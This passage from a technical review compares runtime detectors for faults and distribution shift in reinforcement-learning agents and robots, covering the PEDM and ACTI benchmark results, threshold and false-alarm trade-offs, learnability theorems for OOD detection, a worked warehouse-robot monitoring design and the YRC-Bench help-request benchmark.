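| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The cause was PEDM's threshold, which the researchers set at the highest score in a separate set of normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Suppose normal transitions usually score about 1, but one hard landing in the normal data scored 50. If a fault raises the scores to 5, the AUROC is close to 1 because nearly every abnormal step scores higher than nearly every normal one, but the alarm never goes off because the threshold is 50.

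In a follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and its average delay fell to 12.5 steps. The faults and environments were different, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement. The new threshold also allows false alarms on about 5% of normal steps. An alarm that went off randomly on 5% of steps would "detect" any fault after 19 steps on average (0.95 / 0.05). The 12.5-step delay is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and delays are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

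A time-varying threshold, like SAFE's, can reduce this trade-off. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced the FIPER monitor, describes a constant threshold based on the highest score in each normal run as simple but conservative, and derives a tighter one that varies over time. *FailureSpot* (2026), a failure detector for instruction-following robots, also uses a time-varying threshold. These thresholds apply the idea behind matched-time comparison to a working robot, which has no identical fault-free run for comparison.

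### Six environments and ten policies

The first study used one policy in one simulator. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six environments, training ten policies in each environment. The environments were LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid) and a small version of the arcade game Breakout. Breakout's observations are images, which a fixed random formula converts into 128 numbers.

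The researchers fixed the severities of each fault before running any detector, because choosing them after seeing the scores could favour one detector, even unintentionally. They used a trial policy to measure how much each fault changed the data, for example how far the faulty states were from those of the matching normal run. They then chose five severities whose effects were roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could have in each environment.

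Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this preparation. In Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, strongly scaled physics made the simulation numerically unstable. In the same three environments and Acrobot, longer delays sometimes changed the data less than shorter ones, possibly because movements such as running repeat, so a state from a full cycle earlier resembles the current one. The fault that scales physics under one action failed in LunarLander because at least one of five policies took that action in fewer than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps.

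Only sensor noise, sensor dropout, the sudden shift and the stuck actuator passed in all six environments. The main ranking uses these four faults, so it doesn't cover changes in physics. The researchers originally required six faults and lowered the number to four after seeing which had passed, but before testing any detector.

### ACTI and its simpler control

The follow-up also introduced a detector called ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility). It addresses a weakness of prediction error, which is high for a normal transition that happens to be hard to predict. ACTI uses two networks. One predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, while the other works backwards from s′ and a to s. The detector turns their errors into probabilities and compares them:

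contrast = ln p_forward(s′ | s, a) − ln p_backward(s | s′, a)

If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the two terms should roughly cancel. A fault that affects one direction more than the other should shift the contrast away from its usual value:

score at step t = |contrast − μₜ| / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step t of normal runs. The final score averages the last 20 steps. The absolute value matters because a fault can raise or lower the contrast. In Breakout, the absolute deviation gave an AUROC of 0.922, while the plain contrast gave 0.491 and its negative gave 0.548.

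ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958 compared with PEDM's 0.917, and took less than a hundredth of PEDM's computing time. Its lead was largest at the lowest severity, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

Mittag and colleagues tested whether the backward network had contributed to this result. They built ACTI-Forward, which drops the backward network but keeps the averaging and per-step calibration. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, an insignificant difference, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier. Its area under the precision–recall curve was slightly but significantly higher. The researchers therefore recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI, the detector they had set out to test.

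They suggest that calibrating each step had already removed much of the difficulty the contrast was meant to cancel. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the second network to add much.

Most of ACTI's advantage over PEDM may come from averaging the last 20 steps. At the middle severity, averaging raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, about the same as its overall lead of 0.041, and calibrating each step added another 0.009. PEDM had neither, and the study doesn't include a version of PEDM with both, which would be the fairest comparison. Calibrating each step requires runs that line up in time, so it suits a landing better than a robot that works continuously.

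### How much do actions help?

To measure how much knowing the agent's actions helps detection, the researchers removed them from both of ACTI's networks. In an early trial with one policy, which compared steps within each run, detectors with the actions scored about 0.09 AUROC higher than those without. In the main study, with ten policies per environment and matched times, the advantage was 0.010. The researchers changed both the comparison and the number of policies, so the result doesn't show how much of the original advantage came from score drift.

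The benefit is small partly because a network can usually predict a trained policy's action from the state. In the environments with discrete actions, such as LunarLander, only 5% of actions in the tests were random.

The average of 0.010 also comes from faults for which actions matter little, since noise, dropout and a sudden shift all show up in the states alone. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the five severities, for some of the faults outside the main ranking.

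| Fault and environment | ACTI without actions | ACTI | PEDM | Window statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed observations, LunarLander | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Delayed observations, Breakout | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Scaled physics, LunarLander | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Scaled physics, Acrobot | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Gradual drift, LunarLander | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
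| Gradual drift, Breakout | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Physics scaled under one action, Acrobot | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Physics scaled under one action, Breakout | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

When observations were delayed in LunarLander, using the actions raised ACTI's AUROC from near chance to 0.68. In Breakout, using them made almost no difference, even when the physics changed only when the agent took one particular action.

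Knowing the actions also barely helped detectors notice scaled physics in LunarLander, possibly because of how the benchmark simulates changed physics. It multiplies every change of state by 2.2, so the craft moves 2.2 times as far as its speed implies. A detector can find this mismatch by comparing the craft's speed with its change in position, whatever the engines are doing. A real change in gravity or engine power would alter how quickly the craft gains speed, but its position would still change as its speed implied, so knowing the actions might help more.

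### Results by environment

The ranking of detectors also changed between environments. The next table gives AUROCs for the four faults in the main ranking.

| Environment | ACTI | PEDM | Window statistics | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.934 | 0.885 | 0.913 | 0.816 |
| Acrobot | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.769 |
| Ant | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.652 |
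| Humanoid | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.666 |
| Breakout | 0.909 | 0.805 | 0.879 | 0.693 |
| Average | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.715 |

Kernel density was the best detector for two faults in the first study, but it ranked fourteenth of fifteen here. It scored highest in LunarLander, where each state has eight numbers, and lower in Acrobot, where each state has six. Estimating a density usually gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation for its scores.

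Window statistics beat PEDM in LunarLander, Ant and Breakout but did much worse in Acrobot. Testing only in LunarLander would have given a designer little warning of this. PEDM's result for scaled physics held up well in the follow-up's LunarLander tests. Its average there was 0.790, almost exactly the average of its five scores in the earlier sweep, although the severities differed.

### Faults without rewards, tasks or measured harm

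Both studies use simulators, and every fault starts at a fixed step. Neither includes combined faults, such as a noisy sensor on a craft with a weak engine. Because the faults are public, future designers may tune their detectors to them. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on kinds of fault the designer has not used.

Neither study tests a change in the task. None of the fifteen detectors in the follow-up uses rewards, and when the researchers changed only the rewards, every score stayed the same. The AUROC of a version of CUSUM that used rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the reward change grew.

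The severity levels measure how much a fault changes the data, not how much it harms the agent. The sensor faults did not harm the test flights, because the researchers added them after the flights had ended. A detector gets full credit for an alarm about a disturbance that the policy could handle, even though an operator might prefer to ignore such an alarm.

Two benchmarks from 2021 took more account of harm. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed the physics of CartPole and Pendulum and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They tested detectors only on versions in which the trained agent failed. Danesh and Fern reported how much each fault they introduced reduced the agent's reward. They also left out faults that made the agent fail almost immediately, because such failures are trivial to detect and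 leave no time for a warning. However, they calculated AUROC within single runs, so score drift may have affected their results.

OOD-RL-Bench stores the reward at every step, so its users could report how much each live fault lowers the reward alongside the AUROC. To do the same for the sensor faults, they would first have to send the faulty readings to the policy.

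## Choosing which change to monitor

The table compares the main signals from the seven cases by which changes they can detect, what data they require and how early they can raise an alarm.

| Monitored signal | Changes it can catch | Changes it can miss | Data needed in advance | Can the alarm come before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | New surroundings, camera faults | Small obstacles, changed physics | Images from training conditions | Yes, if the view looks unfamiliar first |
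| Learned features | Changes in things the agent had to recognise in training | Details it learned to ignore, such as the moved coin | Normal runs and access to the network | Yes, if the features respond at all |
| Transitions | Changed physics, broken links between action and effect | Familiar physics in unfamiliar places, small persistent faults | Normal runs, including actions | Yes, if the effect appears before the damage |
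| Windows of readings | Correlated noise, many sensor faults | Delayed readings and other faults that show only beside the actions | Normal runs | Yes, but often only after many steps |
| Rewards or costs | Changes that lower measured performance | Harm that the measure ignores | Often hundreds of scored runs | Only if near misses count |
| Failure scores from a robot's features | Failures that resemble recorded ones | Confident work on the wrong task | Successful and failed runs | Sometimes |
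| Actions compared with a request | Actions that don't fit the request | Harmful actions that do seem to fit | The request, plus a language model or labelled runs to judge the fit | Only if the check comes before each action |

No signal in the table combines an early alarm with silence about harmless changes.

### Three approaches

A designer can name the expected shifts and monitor those, monitor many general statistics, or predict failure whatever its cause.

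Naming the shifts works best when engineers know the working conditions well. Safety engineers already describe these conditions in an operational design domain, which might set limits on rain and wind speed. Hodge and colleagues recommend deriving measurable requirements for the detector at this stage, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate. Once engineers have named a shift, they can collect examples of it, choose the sensor that measures it most directly, and decide in advance how the machine should respond.

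The design domain and the training data can have different limits. In Hodge and colleagues' example, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the car to recognise it. The car may need an alarm for both signs, but only the rare European sign reveals a gap in the training data.

The weakness of a list is that it will be incomplete. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers generally blame OOD data for exactly those failures that occur in conditions nobody represented at design time.

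General statistics are most useful for these unforeseen changes. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring at several levels, from sensor data to the model's response time and outputs. They also recommend monitoring over several timescales, because the lights in a warehouse can fail in an instant while the plants around a farm robot grow slowly. But each added statistic can cause more false alarms, and it is hard to tell from a general detector's alarm what to do next. This approach therefore suits responses that cause little disruption if the alarm is false, such as saving data for an engineer to examine.

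The case for predicting failure is that operators ultimately want to know whether the agent's decisions are wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect inputs the model gets wrong, which they describe as outside the model's scope. They tested how well a perfect OOD detector would identify these inputs, using 27 sets of OOD images and two image classifiers for each set.

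The perfect detector missed the classifier's errors on normal images. These typically made up more than 7% of all errors, even when the OOD images showed new classes, which the classifier can't label correctly. The share was higher when the OOD images were altered versions of normal ones, and the classifier had correctly labelled many of the images that the detector then flagged.

One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of normal images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag every brightened image, and 80.4% of those alarms would be unnecessary because the classifier would be right. The detector would also miss the errors on normal images, which would make up about 24% of all errors (6.3 out of 25.9) if half of all images were brightened.

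The choice of target also affected which detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues ranked six real detectors by how well they caught OOD images and by how well they caught errors, and the two rankings differed. When the researchers removed misclassified images from one detector's normal data, it caught slightly more errors (77% instead of 75%). For a robot, the equivalent would be to leave failed runs out of the normal data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to vision-based landing.

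An agent's output may be wrong without doing harm. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone for which failing to recognise a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. They recommend monitoring whether the whole system is about to perform badly, with the help of sensors that the model doesn't use. But a failure predictor still depends on the designer's choice of recorded failures.

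These approaches work best together. A direct monitor for each harmful shift engineers can name gives the clearest alarms, and a general detector paired with a response that takes little effort can cover some of the rest. Records of actual failures then help engineers find what both have missed.

### What normal data can't teach

An algorithm that learned from normal data to detect every shift might make this choice unnecessary. Fang, Li and colleagues investigated whether such learning is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

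The definition of learnable detection starts with a collection of possible cases, each pairing a normal distribution with a shifted one. The algorithm trains only on normal data. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's error on every pair approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve on that pair.

Suppose a robot normally handles boxes that weigh between 0 and 10 kg, with all weights equally likely. One possible shift would make all the boxes weigh 8 to 10 kg, and another would make them all weigh 0 to 2 kg. The detector is tested on a mix of half normal and half shifted boxes. If the designer knew that the boxes would become heavy, the best rule would flag 8 to 10 kg and be wrong about 10% of the boxes. But if they became light instead, the same rule would be wrong about 60%. Flagging both ranges gives an error of 20% in either case. More normal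 data can't help the designer predict the shift, because the normal boxes are the same whichever shift follows.

Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable, whether measured by error rate or AUROC, if the collection of distributions includes every possible one. The result excludes trivial cases, such as an algorithm with only one rule to choose from.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when normal and shifted data don't overlap, no matter how complex the algorithm's rules are or how much normal data it collects. For example, suppose two normal boxes weighed 3.1 and 3.2 kg, and a shift could consist entirely of boxes that weigh exactly 3.15 kg. To catch every such shift, a detector would have to flag every weight it hadn't already recorded, including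 nearly all new normal ones.

They also calculated that in this situation, if a share α of cases is shifted, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every possible pair. When α is 2%, this limit is 1.96%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have an error of 2%.

Detection becomes possible if shifted data always lie more than a known distance τ from normal data. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a recorded normal case and flag the rest. It catches every shifted case, and its false alarms become rarer as it records more normal data. If the normal data also lie within a region of known maximum size, the designer can calculate in advance how much normal data the detector needs to record.

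That amount may be very large. If weights range from 0 to 10 kg and τ is 0.5 kg, there are 20 intervals of 0.5 kg. The detector needs about 72 boxes on average to record one in each interval, and after that no normal box sets off the alarm. A robot with eight such measurements that varied independently would have 20⁸, or about 26 billion, combinations to cover. Real measurements usually vary together, so they fill far fewer combinations.

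Other assumptions can replace the minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable when normal and shifted data don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes no faster than a known rate.

Fang and colleagues found an exact condition for when detection is learnable, assuming a finite number of possible normal distributions and a bounded range of inputs. Detection is learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution and any margin of error, a single rule comes within that margin of the best possible performance both on normal data and on every shift that might follow. The overlapping box weights fail this condition because no rule can accept every normal box and also flag every heavy one. If all shifted boxes weighed over 12 kg, a rule that flagged weights above 11 kg would satisfy it.

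These theorems cover the worst case and assume that inputs are drawn independently, so they don't predict how often a particular robot's detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties. Still, designers can't guarantee that a detector will catch every shift unless they make assumptions about which shifts are possible.

### A warehouse robot

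Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, uses a camera to read shelf labels and avoid people, and carries goods to a packing station. Over several months, its lens gets smudged, its loads get heavier, and staff relabel the shelves and repaint a wall.

| Change | Is it harmful? | Signal that must register it | When is the alarm needed? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged lens | Yes, if it hides people or obstacles | Images compared with the robot's movement | Before the robot has to brake | Slow down or stop, and request cleaning |
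| Heavier load | Yes, if the robot can no longer stop in time | Weight, or acceleration compared with motor force | Before the robot reaches full speed | Lower the speed limit or refuse the load |
| Relabelled shelves | Yes, because the robot collects the wrong goods | The item's barcode compared with the order | Before the parcel leaves | Hold the item and update the shelf directory |
| Repainted wall | Usually not | The camera's estimate of position compared with the wheels' | Only if the estimates disagree | Carry on and save images for retraining |

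A smudge stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past, so a detector can find it by comparing images as the robot drives. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. If dirt splashes onto the lens when a person is 4 m ahead, the robot can travel 3 m before it has to brake, which gives the detector 1.5 seconds, or 15 images at ten per second. At 1 m/s, the robot would need only 0.25 m to stop, and the detector would have 3.75 seconds. Slowing down at the first weak sign of a smudge therefore gives the detector more time to confirm it.

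The response to a detected shift needs as much care as the detector. Sinha and colleagues warn that a fallback can create new hazards, such as a drone landing on a busy road. A warehouse robot that always stopped in place might block a fire exit. If it had a laser scanner as a second source of information, it could drive slowly to a safe bay instead.

A heavier load may look the same on camera. Suppose the robot and its load used to weigh 150 kg and now weigh 200 kg. With the same braking force, the robot slows at 1.5 m/s² and needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s. A speed limit of 1.73 m/s would bring the stopping distance back to 1 m. A scale under the load is the simplest monitor, because it can register the weight before the robot moves. Without a scale, a transition detector could detect that the motors produce less acceleration than usual.

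Relabelling is a task shift, like the moved coin. Suppose shelf A12 held screws, but the A12 label is now on a shelf of light bulbs. The robot drives to A12 and picks up the bulbs. The labels in the images look familiar, the physics is normal, and a success measure that counts only arrivals at the right label would stay high. Scanning the barcode reveals the mistake, and a delay of several minutes does little damage. Better still, the staff's software could send the robot the new directory before its next trip.

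The repainted wall would probably set off an image detector every time the robot passed. The new paint matters only if the robot uses the wall's appearance to work out where it is. If the camera and the wheels still give the same position, the robot has no reason to stop.

### Sharing out the false alarms

With a general detector for unlisted changes, this design has five detectors. If each raises a false alarm on 1% of normal trips and their errors are independent, the share of normal trips with at least one false alarm is

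1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

At 200 trips a day, that is almost ten interrupted trips. The share would be lower if errors tended to coincide, for example because a bump in the floor disturbed both the camera and the wheels. It can't exceed 5%, the sum of the separate rates.

To keep the total at 1%, the designer could allow each detector 0.2%. A conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 499 normal trips. The shares needn't be equal. If the general detector only saves data and never stops the robot, it can have a looser threshold without using any of the allowance for interruptions.

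Requiring two of the five detectors to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.1% of trips, if each kept its 1% rate. But the robot would then ignore any change that only one detector registers, and the detectors are useful because they respond to different changes.

### Testing without the real shift

A designer can imitate unforeseen shifts by holding out whole kinds of shift during tuning, then testing the detector on them. For example, the designer could tune the warehouse detectors on smudges and heavy loads, then test them on a loose wheel. Holding out only some of the smudges would show how well the detectors handle new smudges, but not new kinds of fault. Wibowo and colleagues likewise warn that good performance under one source of shift doesn't establish good performance under another. None of the studies they selected tested a change in the observation mechanism or in policy execution.

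Sinha and colleagues call for shared benchmarks with held-out scenarios that resemble the failures of a mature system. They consider many existing tests rudimentary, such as those that change day to night or swap cups for bowls. They also note that a vehicle trained in mixed weather usually encounters only one kind of weather on a given trip. The designer should therefore also hold out whole days of normal data, because steps from the same day are too similar to test false alarms fairly.

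The test should also include harmless changes, such as the repainted wall, and count an alarm as false if it would stop the robot for one of them.

A detector is worth installing only if it catches more faults in time than random alarms at the same rate would. For example, if a fault begins 100 steps before it causes damage, an alarm that goes off at random on 1% of steps has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of going off at least once before the damage.

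*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert and take it back. Its 19 environments are three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent must decide when to ask for help in unfamiliar conditions, but the designer has no access to those conditions or to the expert during training.

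To choose settings without that access, Danesh and colleagues simulate deployment under the training conditions. They train a weakened agent, for example by giving it 10 demonstrations of a robot-arm task instead of 100. The weakened agent stands in for the deployed agent, and the fully trained agent for the expert. The designer then chooses the threshold that works best for this pair.

To use the simulation, the designer still has to know roughly how badly the agent will perform after the real shift. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't produce a weakened agent with suitable performance. A weak agent under training conditions makes mistakes without necessarily meeting anything unfamiliar, so the simulation seems better suited to measures of uncertainty than to OOD detectors. Even so, choosing the settings under the true test conditions instead of in the simulation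 improved results only slightly in most environments, though CoinRun was one of the exceptions.

One study compared 23 methods by the agent's reward minus a penalty for each step of help, across a range of penalty sizes. No method was consistently best, and even the most successful came first in only three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

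The OOD detectors all used Deep SVDD, which measures distance from a fixed centre. Danesh and colleagues tested it with all seven combinations of the raw observation, the agent's learned features and the agent's action probabilities. The combination of features and action probabilities came close to a reference policy trained under the test conditions in LavaGap, a grid world with deadly lava. Uncertainty measures based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot-arm tasks.

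Raw observations were the most useful input for the reference policies, improving their results in 15 environments, but they aren't necessarily the best input for an OOD detector. The reference policies could learn from reward which parts of an image indicated a need for help, while Deep SVDD learns only what normal data look like. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier CoinRun tests, Deep SVDD did better with learned features than with images.

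The comparison may also underrate Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues left its settings at their defaults. They spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest normal scores, but used percentiles for the logit measures. If nearly all normal scores were between 1 and 2 but one was 50, ten equal steps would put the second candidate at 5.9, above almost every normal score. The paper's appendix also states the decision rule backwards, saying that the agent asks for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code did the same, the agent would have asked for help in the most familiar situations.
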